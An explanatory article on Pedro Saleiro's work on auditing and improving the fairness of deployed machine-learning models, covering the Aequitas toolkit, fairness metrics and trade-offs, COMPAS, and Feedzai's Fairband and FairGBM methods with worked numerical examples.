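# Pedro Saleiro's views on deploying fair machine learning in practice

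## Who is Pedro Saleiro, and what does it mean for a deployed model to be unfair?

Pedro Saleiro is a Portuguese computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Governments and companies use such programs to help decide whom to inspect, whom to offer a social service, and which bank account applications to refuse. For much of his career, Saleiro has studied whether these decisions go wrong more often for some groups of people than for others, and what the people who build and buy these systems should do about it. His best-known work is Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for measuring such differences, which he and seven co-authors at the University of Chicago presented in 2018.

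### Career

Saleiro worked on text mining before he worked on fairness. His 2017 doctoral thesis at the Faculty of Engineering of the University of Porto, *Entity Retrieval and Text Mining for Online Reputation Monitoring*, deals with tracking what people write online about a person or an organisation. He wrote it under his full name, Pedro dos Santos Saleiro da Cruz.

He went from Porto to the University of Chicago as a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Data Science and Public Policy, where he worked with Rayid Ghani, the chief data scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 election campaign. IVADO's *Pedro Saleiro*, a biographical note from these years, lists projects with governments and non-profit organisations in criminal justice, healthcare and the future of the workforce, as well as his work on tools for detecting bias. The exact dates of his stay are uncertain. The Chicago group released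 Aequitas in May 2018, and a news item from his old faculty in Porto, *The Portuguese that fights social discrimination alongside Barack Obama's former analyst* (2019), described him as still in Chicago on 7 May 2019, aged 32.

He moved soon afterwards to Feedzai, which sells software for detecting financial fraud. The Org, a website of company organisation charts, gives June 2019 as the earliest date for his roles there, though it does not match its dates to job titles. A conference biography from that year, PyCon DE's *Pedro Saleiro*, says he led a new Feedzai research group called FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics). FEP's *Pedro Saleiro*, a seminar biography, adds that he was responsible for work on auditing bias, explaining the decisions of AI systems that look for financial crime, and running experiments with live systems. He rose to senior director of AI research.

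Saleiro is now chief AI officer of Opnova, which builds AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for the IT, security and compliance departments of large organisations. Its chief executive, Sinan Eren, told the business site Pulse 2.0, in *Opnova*, that the plan took shape at the end of 2023 and that work began on 1 April, presumably of 2024. In October 2024, The Portugal News (2024) named Saleiro, "formerly of Feedzai", as one of four founders and reported a first funding round of $3.75 million. Opnova's business is not fairness, but Saleiro still speaks in public about who is accountable for AI systems, most recently in an interview of November 2026.

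### The gap between research and practice

By 2018 researchers had proposed many definitions of fairness for predictive models. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) thought practitioners had gained little from them. They wrote that there was no consensus on which definition to use and very few resources for applying any of them. As a result, auditing, by which they meant systematically measuring how a model treats different groups, was not yet standard practice.

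Part of their complaint was that much of the research compared only two groups on a single measure, or weighed one pair of measures against each other, and often relied on synthetic data or on small public data sets far removed from any real decision. The main exception was COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that the news organisation ProPublica had investigated in 2016. The Chicago group also cited a comparison by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, which suggested that methods for making models fairer were more brittle than people had thought. A health department deciding whether to trust a particular model would have found little help in this literature.

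In its own projects, however, the group had found that the main barrier was a lack of sustained contact between data scientists and policymakers. Data scientists had no established tradition of studying the ethical consequences of biased models, and policymakers lacked the technical knowledge to make specific design decisions. Before releasing Aequitas, the group asked both data scientists and policymakers to try it on real projects. Both complained that the number of metrics confused them and that they had no guidance on matching a metric to their problem.

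The group based this diagnosis on its experience with public agencies, not on a survey of how many organisations audited their models. The shortage of tools was also beginning to ease. Saleiro and his co-authors mentioned several open-source packages, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, which appeared the same year, but they argued that most of the available code was ad hoc and that officials needed help working out what the numbers meant for a given policy. Two years later, the abstract of a joint tutorial at the data-mining conference KDD, *Dealing with Bias and Fairness in Data Science Systems* (2020), still described a lack of training materials, methodologies and tools for people working on real systems.

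Saleiro put the concern more simply when speaking for himself in Porto.pt's *Alumnus from the UP developed the Aequitas to detect discrimination*, an undated article from his time in Chicago. He imagined a system that predicts which pupils will leave school early. It has to work as well in the interior of Portugal as on the coast, he said, and as well for ethnic minorities as for everyone else, or it will make existing inequalities worse. He called it imperative to audit such systems and publish the results before public bodies use them. His call for publication goes beyond the joint paper, which concentrates on audits by a system's developers and by the officials who must accept or reject it.

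### How a score becomes a decision

Most of the systems in this work are risk models. The developer collects past cases whose outcome is known, for example bank accounts that turned out to be fraudulent or legitimate, and trains the model to predict the outcome from the information the bank had when the customer applied. The model then gives each new applicant a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a higher predicted risk.

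Somebody must set a threshold before the scores can be used to make decisions. The system then flags everyone who scores at or above it. A bank may choose the threshold based on how many honest customers it is willing to turn away. Public agencies more often start from their capacity. They rank people by score and act on the first k, where k is the number of places, inspectors or caseworkers available. In one of the Chicago projects, a city wanted to offer preventative help to 150 of the roughly 400,000 people who had repeatedly come into contact with the criminal justice system, so the threshold was the score of the person ranked 150th.

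In fraud detection, a flagged fraudster is a true positive and a flagged honest customer is a false positive. A fraudster whom the model lets through is a false negative, and an honest customer whom it lets through is a true negative. ("Positive" means only that the model predicts the trait it was built to look for, here fraud.) Counting these four outcomes gives the rates on which most fairness metrics depend:

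- The **false positive rate** is the share of honest people whom the model wrongly flags: false positives divided by all honest people.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of fraudsters whom the model misses: false negatives divided by all fraudsters.
- **Recall**, or the true positive rate, is the share of fraudsters whom the model catches. It equals one minus the false negative rate.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who really are fraudsters: true positives divided by everyone flagged.

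A false positive rate of 3% means that the model flags 3% of all honest people, not that 3% of the people it flags are honest. Where fraud is rare, the honest people it flags can far outnumber the fraudsters it catches. Moving the threshold does not remove this problem, because lowering it catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, and raising it does the opposite.

An analyst turns an error rate into a fairness metric by calculating it separately for groups that differ in a protected attribute, such as age, sex or race, and comparing the results. Saleiro and colleagues divide one group's rate by that of a chosen reference group and call the result a disparity, so a disparity of 1 means equal treatment on that measure. **Predictive equality** requires groups to have equal false positive rates. **Equal opportunity**, which the Chicago group credits to Moritz Hardt and colleagues,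 requires equal true positive rates. A model that satisfies both has equalized odds.

These definitions all concern a model's results. Other definitions include fair treatment, which a model satisfies if it doesn't explicitly use the protected attribute, and individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people whatever their group. Aequitas measures results, and one good reason to do so is that a model that doesn't use age can still make more mistakes about older people, since other facts about an applicant, such as income or years at the same address, tend to correlate with age.

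### An invented example

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag suspected fraudsters among applicants for new accounts, and rejects everyone the model flags. The figures that follow are invented.

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudsters | 100 | 100 |
| Honest applicants | 9,900 | 4,900 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 297 | 441 |
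| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 9% |
| Precision | about 19% | about 14% |

The model catches 70 of every 100 fraudsters in either group, so it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But it fails predictive equality badly, because an honest older applicant is three times as likely to be turned away as an honest younger one, a disparity of 3 with the younger group as reference. If the model had flagged honest older applicants at the younger group's rate, it would have turned away 147 of them instead of 441.

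The bank could not learn any of this from overall accuracy. The model is right about 94.7% of all applicants, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 98.7%, because only 200 of the 15,000 are fraudsters.

The bank might defend itself by pointing out that fraud is twice as common among the older applicants, at 2% against 1%, and that it should therefore expect to flag more of them. That is true of flags in general. But the false positive rate counts only honest people, and it is no comfort to an honest applicant that other people of the same age commit fraud more often. A critic, for their part, cannot simply demand that the bank make everything equal. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and p the proportion of fraudsters in a group, then

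precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

If two groups have the same r and f but different p, their precision must also differ (unless the model catches no fraudsters or never flags an honest person). Suppose the bank lowered the older group's false positive rate to 3% and kept recall at 70%. It would then flag 70 older fraudsters and 147 honest older people, and precision in that group would rise to about 32%, against 19% among the young. The model would satisfy both predictive equality and equal opportunity, but a flag on a younger applicant would be weaker evidence of fraud than a flag on an older one.

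Saleiro and colleagues cite a related result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova. A model is calibrated if the same score means the same chance of the outcome in every group. When the outcome is more common in some groups than in others, a calibrated model cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups unless it predicts perfectly. The lack of consensus on definitions therefore reflects, at least in part, a conflict between the definitions themselves, and somebody has to choose among them.

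In the invented case, equal recall seems fairly clearly the worse choice, at least for the applicants. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity, which requires equal recall, for decisions in which the positive outcome is an advantage, such as a loan, but here the positive outcome is a refusal. Equal recall means that the bank catches fraudsters equally well in both groups, which matters to the bank but does not protect honest older applicants.

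### Saleiro's own words and joint work

Pedro Saleiro's page on the bibliography site csauthors.net lists at least 43 of his papers from 2013 to 2024. He wrote his main papers on fairness with others. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists five authors for FairGBM, a method for training fairer models, and eight for a 2024 successor to the original toolkit. The record of Saleiro speaking alone consists of press interviews and talks, including a recorded 2019 conference tutorial, *Tutorial: Fairness in decision-making with AI*.

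The abstract of that solo tutorial, PyCon DE's *Fairness in decision-making with AI*, matches the opening of the joint Aequitas paper almost word for word, so even his solo work is not clearly separate from the group's. He was willing to present the argument under his own name, but this does not show that he wrote it. A claim that appears only in a joint paper belongs to the whole group, and there is a stronger case for calling it Saleiro's view if he repeats it alone.

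Newspapers tend to give Saleiro too much credit. Porto.pt credits Aequitas to him alone, and so does Aguiar (2025), in *Mulheres ocupam 80% dos empregos ameaçados pela IA*, an article on women and AI at work. In Aguiar's article, Sandra Ribeiro, the head of Portugal's commission for gender equality, tells a story about a diabetes programme that missed Hispanic patients, but it could be mistaken for Saleiro's because it comes directly after his name.

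Company statements are also uncertain evidence of Saleiro's views. Feedzai's author page for Pedro Bizarro, one of the company's founders, has posts announcing FairGBM and praising recent proposals for regulating AI. Saleiro co-wrote the FairGBM paper, so he presumably agrees with its technical claims, but he has no comparable connection to the post on regulation.

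## How should a team audit a model and choose a fairness metric?

Saleiro has argued that data scientists should not be the ones to choose among conflicting definitions of fairness. In PyCon DE's transcript of his 2019 tutorial, he told an audience that included many data scientists that their job is to measure how a model affects different groups and to give decision-makers "a systematic menu of options". In the Chicago projects, he said, the organisation that would use the model decided which groups and which harms it cared about. He had planned the session as a hands-on lesson in Aequitas, but he spent most of it on how to reason about the results, because earlier audiences had found that harder than using the software.

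### Setting goals before building

According to the session's abstract on PyCon DE's programme page, a team first defines its fairness goals and decides how to weigh them against efficiency, then selects metrics, builds and selects models that meet the goals, validates the result, and monitors the system once it is running. Many teams instead train a large number of models, keep the one with the best overall score, and only then check how it treats different groups, if they check at all. Saleiro objected that two models with the same overall score can make very different mistakes about different groups, so a team that has kept only one model has already discarded most of its options. His 2020 tutorial with Kit Rodolfa and Rayid Ghani, *Dealing with Bias and Fairness in Data Science Systems*, likewise treated fairness as a primary measure for building and selecting models. The three also wrote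 the chapter "Bias and Fairness" in the second edition of the textbook *Big Data and Social Science*.

The goals depend on what the organisation will do with a prediction. Saleiro's main example was a project in Johnson County, Kansas, that predicted which people with signs of mental illness and a recent jail booking would be booked again within a year. Mental health workers would contact those at highest risk and offer help. Only the mental health service received the predictions. He said that if the police had received them, they could have used the same list to arrest people in advance. The model's error rates would have been identical, but a mistake would have led to an unnecessary arrest instead of an unnecessary phone call.

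In 2019 Saleiro left the organisation to set the goals. Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng gave more attention to the people affected in their 2023 workshop, *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, in which Saleiro took no part. In their exercise on diabetes screening, participants write down what each outcome means for each party. A patient who needs screening and misses it is harmed. A healthy patient who is screened loses little, but the programme's administrator has wasted money. The administrator may therefore want to compare false positive rates, while patients may want to compare false negative rates. They disagree about whose loss matters more, and an audit can't settle that.

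### Running an audit

Aequitas needs a table with one row per person, containing the model's prediction, the protected attributes and, if the team wants to compare errors, the true outcome. If the model produces scores, the team must also supply the threshold or the number of people to be selected. The table must include the protected attributes even if the model didn't use them. Saleiro said the most common misconception in the field is that leaving out race or gender makes a model fair, and he advised keeping such an attribute in the model if it improves the predictions. (A lender would have to check that advice against discrimination law.) Aequitas automatically sorts numerical attributes such as age into bands, but he recommended that teams set the bands themselves, since the automatic ones may not be relevant to the decision.

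True outcomes are often the hardest audit data to get. Saleiro noted in the tutorial that a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have committed fraud. To calculate a false positive rate, the bank needs either data from applicants it accepted regardless of their score or an analyst's guess.

The calculation itself has three steps, which the textbook's workbook, *Bias and Fairness*, matches to three parts of the software: define the groups, calculate the disparities, and test them against a tolerance. For the second step the user can choose a historically favoured group as the reference, or the largest group, or whichever group has the lowest value on the metric. In the third step, as Saleiro and colleagues define it, a disparity counts as fair if

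τ ≤ disparity ≤ 1/τ,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. Their example is τ = 0.8, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.25.

The report for the invented bank in the previous section would look like this, with younger applicants as the reference group. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are honest, or one minus precision.

| Metric | Younger | Older | Disparity | Within 0.8 to 1.25? |
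|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 3.7% | 10.2% | 2.78 | No |
| False positive rate | 3% | 9% | 3.00 | No |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | Yes |
| False discovery rate | 80.9% | 86.3% | 1.07 | Yes |

A bank that had not committed to a metric beforehand could truthfully announce that its model passed two fairness measures. This seems to me the best practical reason to choose the metric first.

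With more than two groups, the choice of reference group can also change the audit's result. Suppose three age groups have false positive rates of 3%, 3.6% and 4.2%. If the group with the lowest rate is the reference, the group with the highest has a disparity of 1.4 and fails. If the middle group is the reference, the other two have disparities of 0.83 and 1.17, and all three pass.

The usual tolerance of 80% comes from American discrimination law, where, as Saleiro explained it, juries had found discrimination when one group received a benefit at less than 80% of the majority's rate. He told his audience that the boundary was arbitrary and that he did not know whether a result just inside it was fine. A further objection is that the legal rule concerned how often people receive a benefit, and nothing in its history justifies giving honest customers of one age 25% more wrongful refusals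 than those of another. A ratio also doesn't show how many people are affected. False positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% fail the test, though they differ by one honest person in a thousand, whereas rates of 40% and 50% pass, though they differ by a hundred in a thousand. Users of Aequitas can change the tolerance, τ, so the problem is less the formula than accepting the usual value without thought. The charts in the original paper, which colour each result green or red, probably don't help.

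A single mistake in a small group can also change an audit's result. In the tutorial's worked example, a model flags ten of twenty people and makes four false positives, two among the eight white people without the predicted trait and two among the six non-white people without it. The false positive rates are 25% and 33%, a disparity of 1.33, which fails. With one fewer mistake in the non-white group, the disparity would have been 0.67, which fails in the other direction. Aequitas includes a statistical test for this reason, and the COMPAS example in its documentation, *The Bias and Fairness Audit Toolkit for Machine Learning*, separately checks whether small groups could explain an apparent unfairness. Neither removes the limitation Saleiro himself stressed, that an audit describes one sample and next month's applicants may differ.

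### The fairness tree

The Chicago group developed its "fairness tree" with policymakers after the toolkit's first users complained about the number of metrics. The tree is a decision diagram that uses questions about a policy to narrow the choice to one or two metrics.

At the first fork, an organisation chooses whether to focus on representation or errors. If it cares only about who gets selected, it might want equal numbers from two groups, as a university might in admissions, or demographic parity, as a city might if it wants each group's share of the places to match its share of the population. If it cares about mistakes, in Saleiro's spoken version it must then decide whether it trusts its records of past outcomes. If the police recorded offences more readily in one neighbourhood than in another, error rates based on those records will be misleading. In that case he suggested counterfactual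 methods, such as looking for people who match on every other input but have different recorded outcomes.

The team should next determine whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. If it hurts people, the team should compare false positives, and if it helps them, false negatives. Saleiro advised teams to ignore the metrics meant for the other kind of intervention, because they distract from the harm that matters. He made an exception for decisions that affect two sets of people. When a team uses a model to choose which homes social workers inspect, a false positive intrudes on good parents and a false negative leaves a child in danger, so the team has to watch both.

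The team still has to decide what to divide the errors by. Saleiro's example was a model that helps decide who stays in jail before trial. One person might call it fair if it wrongly detained equal numbers from each group, and another if it wrongly detained an equal share of each group's population. A third might require that the same share of detainees in each group be there by mistake (equal false discovery rates). A fourth might require that people who would not have reoffended face the same chance of wrongful detention in each group (equal false positive rates). Saleiro found the last two the most interesting.

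The refused bank account is fairly easy to place on the tree. Refusal is punitive, and honest applicants want to know how likely the bank is to turn them away, which points to the false positive rate. The false discovery rate is less useful here, since it can look nearly equal across groups just because most flags in both are wrong.

Choosing a metric is harder when social services are scarce. In the project that offered preventative help to 150 out of about 400,000 people, Saleiro and colleagues treated the help as assistive, so they looked at false negatives. Because there were so few places, they chose the false omission rate, which is the share of unselected people who go on to reoffend, over the false negative rate. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a disparity ratio of 1.6. The ratio was 1.3 for Hispanic people relative to white people, and 2 for people aged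 18 to 25 relative to those aged 36 to 55.

I doubt that the false omission rate was the right metric. Choosing people at random would have been correct 4.4% of the time, which implies that about 17,600 of the 400,000 would reoffend. With 150 places, the programme could reach fewer than 1% of them, so the false negative rate would be above 99% in nearly any group, whatever the model did. The model could barely change the false omission rate either, because when almost nobody is selected, a group's rate is close to its overall rate of reoffending. The paper's percentages imply that there were roughly 90,000 African Americans in the data. If the city had given all 150 places to African Americans who were going to reoffend, their false omission rate would have fallen only from 5.6% to about 5.5%. The disparity of 1.6 therefore mostly reflects differences in reoffending between groups and is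 very little evidence about the model. For the same reason, it is hard to see how the city's existing method could have done much worse on this metric, although the paper reports that it did, without giving the figures.

Recall would have been more informative than the false negative rate. If the programme reached 1% of the people in need in one group and 0.5% in another, the recall disparity would be 2, but the false negative rates would be almost the same, at 99% and 99.5%.

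The false omission rate makes more sense in the group's second project, with an HIV clinic that could help about 10% of its patients to stay in treatment. The model missed fewer patients than rules based on clinicians' judgement. Compared with those rules, it lowered the rate from 10.7% to 8.6% for white patients and from 7.7% to 7.2% for African Americans, which reduced the disparity from 1.39 to 1.19. The rate also fell from 10% to 8.9% for men and from 6.4% to 5.7% for women, but the disparity between them stayed at 1.56. The paper concludes that the biases were "much more pronounced" under the clinicians' rules, but because it defines bias as a ratio, this is true for race and not for sex.

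The tree has had some influence. openresearch.amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook*, the city of Amsterdam's guide to fair models, also has readers choose a metric with a "Fairness tree", after working out which groups a system might harm. Ghani and colleagues call the Chicago tree a starting point for a conversation between technical experts, policymakers and the people affected, and say it is not "the answer".

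A team has to make some important decisions before it uses the tree, even as a starting point. Microsoft's *FAT 2019 tutorial algorithmic bias in practice* (2019) warned practitioners that "You don't model your way to a fair world" and that some systems should not exist at all. A team that applies the tree to such a system can end up distributing a harm evenly. According to the lecture slides *Fairness II*, which cite a tutorial from the same 2019 conference, 73% of practitioners dealt with fairness problems by collecting more data, a remedy that an audit does little to guide. Aequitas can show a team which group suffers the errors, but it can't show whether the cause is missing data, bad labels or something else. Saleiro listed tracing the sources of bias among the field's main research problems.

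### COMPAS and the limits of equality

The toolkit's standard example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Saleiro used it in his tutorial to show that Aequitas reproduced ProPublica's main finding. The course slides *Bias and fairness of ML models* give the following error rates, credited to Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani. White defendants are the reference group for the disparities.

| Metric | White defendants | Black defendants | Disparity |
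|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 45% | 1.96 |
| False negative rate | 48% | 28% | 0.58 |
| False discovery rate | 41% | 37% | 0.90 |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to be rated low risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that precision, and hence the false discovery rate, was similar for both races. With a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25, Aequitas would flag the disparities ProPublica found but pass COMPAS on the false discovery rate.

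The fairness tree doesn't resolve the dispute either. Using the score to detain people is punitive, but the tree's punitive branch includes both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. A court could also use the score to choose people for a treatment programme. The false negative rate would then be the relevant metric, and white defendants would be the group more often passed over. The choice of metric depends on what the score is for and whose complaint the team takes most seriously.

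COMPAS could not have satisfied everyone exactly. If p is the proportion of a group that reoffends, the formula for precision in the previous section can be rearranged to give

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR),

where FDR and FNR are the false discovery and false negative rates. In the COMPAS data, according to the course notes *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, p was 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white ones. Suppose a new version of the tool had a false discovery rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 28% for both races. The false positive rate would then have to be about 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones. The disparity of 1.63 is just the ratio of the two values of p/(1 − p), and no amount of retraining can remove it while the other two rates stay equal.

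Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, replied that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They found that many combinations of error rates are possible if each rate may differ between groups by up to five percentage points. This held even when the share of people with the predicted trait differed between groups by ten points, and sometimes by twenty. COMPAS falls within that range. The formula would allow, for example, false discovery rates of 30% for Black and 35% for white defendants, false negative rates of 50% and 45%, and false positive rates of about 23% and 19%. Each pair of rates differs by at most five points and has a disparity between 0.8 and 1.25.

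Bell and colleagues tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a protected attribute, drawn from five real data sets. In 29 of them, for at least one group size, they found a group of people whose selection would nearly equalise all three metrics without reducing precision. But their program used the true outcomes to choose these people. A working model has to choose before anyone knows the outcomes, and the paper leaves open how to find one that achieves the same result. The findings refute the idea that the metrics always conflict in practice, which is worth knowing before a team gives up on all but one of them. They are weaker evidence that a particular team will succeed in building such a model.

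The result is also less reassuring for a bank. Bell and colleagues found the most room for compromise when about half of each group had the predicted trait, and much less when the trait was rare. They found no solution in one task where about 11% of Ukrainian pupils had the exam result being predicted and the rural and urban rates differed by 18 points. Fraud is usually far rarer. A five-point margin is also far too wide when error rates are small. False positive rates of 3% and 8% would satisfy it, although honest people in the second group would be almost three times as likely to be refused an account.

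### Aequitas Flow

The first version of Aequitas measured disparities but had no methods for reducing them. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added 15 methods, including ordinary machine-learning methods for comparison. Some of the others change the training data, some change the training itself, and some adjust the scores or thresholds afterwards. The package also came with 11 data sets, including a collection on bank account fraud. A user can run many methods with many settings, and the software audits every resulting model.

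Saleiro and his co-authors thought that the two most popular alternatives to Aequitas Flow, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, left too much to users, who had to write code or find other packages to split the data, search for good settings, set thresholds and plot the results. In their comparison, only Aequitas Flow had a built-in search over settings and a way to compare methods. Unlike the other two, it does not support regression, the prediction of quantities such as income.

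The most useful addition for a team choosing a model is probably a chart that plots each trained model by performance and fairness. A line joins the models that no other model beats on both. This comes close to the menu of options that Saleiro described in 2019, with the metrics chosen in advance and the alternatives still available. However, the software also highlights one model as the best trade-off, which requires an assumption about how much performance a given gain in fairness is worth. A team that accepts the highlighted model without weighing that trade-off skips the decision Saleiro wanted to leave to the people responsible for the policy.

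## Does making a model fairer make it less accurate?

In the papers Saleiro co-wrote, a fairer fraud model usually catches slightly less fraud. But his employer, Feedzai, calls the choice between fairness and performance a "false choice" in *Built-in Responsible AI* (2023), a post on its website. According to the post, a tool called Fairband makes models 93% fairer on average at no additional training cost, and another called FairGBM doubles fairness without any loss of detection. The post is unsigned, so these are the company's words rather than Saleiro's. Feedzai (2021) had already given the 93% figure in a press release that promised a "near-zero sacrifice" of accuracy and quoted Pedro Bizarro.

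"No additional training cost" refers to computing time, and a model that takes little computing time to train can still miss more fraud. "False choice" could mean either that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy at all, or that the reduction is small once a team has looked for better models. The papers support the second reading.

### Measuring performance when fraud is rare

Saleiro and his colleagues tested both tools on more than 500,000 real applications for accounts at a large European bank. Only about 1% were fraudulent, so accuracy was not a useful measure. The researchers used recall instead, and because anyone can raise recall by flagging more people, they fixed the overall false positive rate at 5%. Banks often set such a limit because customers they wrongly refuse may go elsewhere. A 5% limit is still generous. Among 100,000 applicants, 1,000 of them fraudsters, a model with 67% recall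 would catch 670 fraudsters and turn away 4,950 honest people, about seven for each fraudster caught.

They measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' false positive rates by the higher. A score of 100% means predictive equality, and a score of 33% means that honest people in one group are three times as likely to be refused as those in the other.

The bank's data are confidential, so Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, including Saleiro (2022), published six synthetic versions in *Turning the Tables*. Each of these Bank Account Fraud datasets contains a million artificial applications, with 30 pieces of information per application. The team added noise to the real records to protect privacy, then trained a generative model to imitate them. In the basic version, 23% of applicants are over 50, and their fraud rate is 1.8%, compared with 0.9% for everyone else. The team suggested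 that fraudsters may prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them larger credit lines, in which case many of the fraudsters recorded as over 50 are actually younger.

The team then trained 100 models on each version without regard to fairness. On the basic version, the models with the best recall scored only about 30% for fairness, so honest applicants over 50 were more than three times as likely as younger ones to be turned away. The other versions vary the size of the groups, their fraud rates and how easy their fraud is to detect. In two of them, the pattern changes between the training and test months, and the models that did best on the basic version did not always do best there.

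### Fairband

Before training a model, a developer has to choose settings such as the type of model, the number of decision trees and the speed of learning. Nobody knows the best settings in advance, so developers try many combinations and keep the one that performs best. Saleiro objected to keeping only the best performer in his 2019 tutorial because it discards most of a team's options. In *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained thousands of models on Adult, a set of American census data about income. One was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate model and only 0.8% less accurate.

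Fairband, which Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) developed further in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, changes how the search ranks its candidates. It builds on an existing method called Hyperband. One round starts with 81 combinations of settings and trains each on about 1% of the data. The best 27 go on to train on about 4%, the best nine on 11%, the best three on 33%, and the winner on everything. Other rounds start with fewer combinations and more data. Hyperband ranks models by performance, whereas Fairband ranks them by

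α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness,

where α is the weight on performance. A developer can set α or let the software do it:

α = 0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance).

If the models so far are fair but perform poorly, α rises and gives performance more weight in the search, and if they perform well but are unfair, α falls. The search uses the same computing budget as before, so the claim about training cost is correct for any company that already runs such a search.

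The researchers also tried Fairband on three public data sets: Adult, COMPAS, and requests for school funding from the charity DonorsChoose. They measured performance by recall for fraud and by precision for the rest. For Adult and DonorsChoose, where they imagined a programme that helps people, the fairness score compares recall instead of false positive rates. The results on test data were:

| Data | Performance, ordinary search | Performance, Fairband | Fairness, ordinary search | Fairness, Fairband |
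|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 68.4% | 64.0% | 35.2% | 74.2% |
| DonorsChoose | 53.6% | 50.7% | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Adult | 99.0% | 91.6% | 54.1% | 90.9% |
| COMPAS | 73.6% | 70.1% | 51.2% | 90.0% |

For account fraud, the paper reports a 111% relative increase in fairness and a 6% relative decrease in performance. Recall fell by 4.4 percentage points, so the bank would miss 360 of every 1,000 fraudsters instead of 316, an increase of 14%. That may well be worth accepting, but it is not "near-zero", and Jesus and colleagues warned that a drop of a few percentage points often means millions in fraud losses. The fairer model would still fail an audit with the usual 80% tolerance.

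The gains in the four rows are 111%, 147%, 68% and 76%, an average of about 100%. None is 93%, and Feedzai did not say in its release which experiment that figure came from. A percentage gain is a poor guide to how fair the final model is, because it depends on how unfair the first model was. Fairness rose by a much smaller percentage on Adult than on the fraud data, yet the Adult model ended up fairer.

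Performance fell by about 5% to 7% in every row, although on COMPAS the fall was too small to rule out chance. The paper's conclusion refers to "the known inverse relation between fairness and predictive performance", which is hard to reconcile with calling the choice between fairness and accuracy a false one. The paper's more useful finding is that models at any given level of performance varied in fairness, and that the ordinary search tended to find the less fair ones.

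Research outside Feedzai also supports searching. In *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023) used a different automated search on four fairness problems and 16 models. Their search repaired 60 of 64 cases of unfairness, while existing methods repaired at most 44.

### FairGBM

Fairband chooses among models that ordinary training produces, while FairGBM changes the training itself. Cruz, Belém and colleagues, again including Saleiro, presented the method in *FairGBM* (2022). It applies to gradient-boosted decision trees, which are popular for data in tables because they are fast and accurate. A boosted model is a sum of many small trees. At each step, the software works out whether a slightly higher or lower score for each past case would reduce the model's error. This direction is the gradient, and the software builds the next tree to move the scores along it.

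To make the model fair as well as accurate, FairGBM adds a penalty for treating groups differently. With two groups it minimises roughly

prediction error + λ × (error rate of the worse-treated group − error rate of the other group),

where λ is the size of the penalty. The difficulty is that a false positive rate has no useful gradient. An honest applicant is either above the threshold or below it, and a slight change in the score usually makes no difference. FairGBM therefore replaces the count of false positives with a smooth stand-in. For an honest applicant with score s (on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of fraud), the stand-in is log(1 + eˢ). This grows steadily with the score, so every small reduction counts.

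Training then alternates between two updates:

1. The software adds a tree that reduces the prediction error plus the penalty, using the smooth stand-in.
2. It measures the real gap in error rates and raises λ in proportion to whatever gap remains.

The second update must use the real error rates because a model could close the gap in the stand-in and still flag one group more often. The first update closes the gap by lowering the scores of honest people in the worse-treated group and raising the scores of honest people in the other group. For the fraud data, the researchers also added a constraint that kept the overall false positive rate at or below 5%.

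They compared FairGBM with LightGBM, the ordinary boosting software on which they had built it, and with three fairness methods based on Microsoft's Fairlearn package. They could not use one of the three on the fraud data, because it gives yes-or-no answers and so offers no way to meet the 5% limit. For each method they picked the model with the best weighted sum of recall and fairness, and they repeated this with different weights. These are the average test results on the fraud data:

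| Model | Weight on recall | Recall | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.95 | 67.3% | 36.0% |
| FairGBM | 0.95 | 66.6% | 80.2% |
| FairGBM | 0.75 | 65.9% | 87.5% |
| FairGBM | 0.50 | 64.7% | 90.1% |

The first two rows are good evidence for Feedzai's claim about FairGBM. Fairness more than doubled, from 36% to 80%, while recall fell by 0.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Further gains in fairness came with larger losses of recall per point. Recall fell by another 0.7 points for the next seven points of fairness, and by 1.2 for the last three. These estimates are rough because the differences between the FairGBM rows are small compared with the variation between trials, but the direction is what one would expect if a trade-off exists and most models are far from the best available compromise.

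Cruz and colleagues also reported that FairGBM beat LightGBM on both recall and fairness at the two lower weights, but the LightGBM models their rule selected at those weights had recall of only 61.1% and 55.8%. A bank that cared only about catching fraud would use the model in the first row, and FairGBM always has lower recall than that model.

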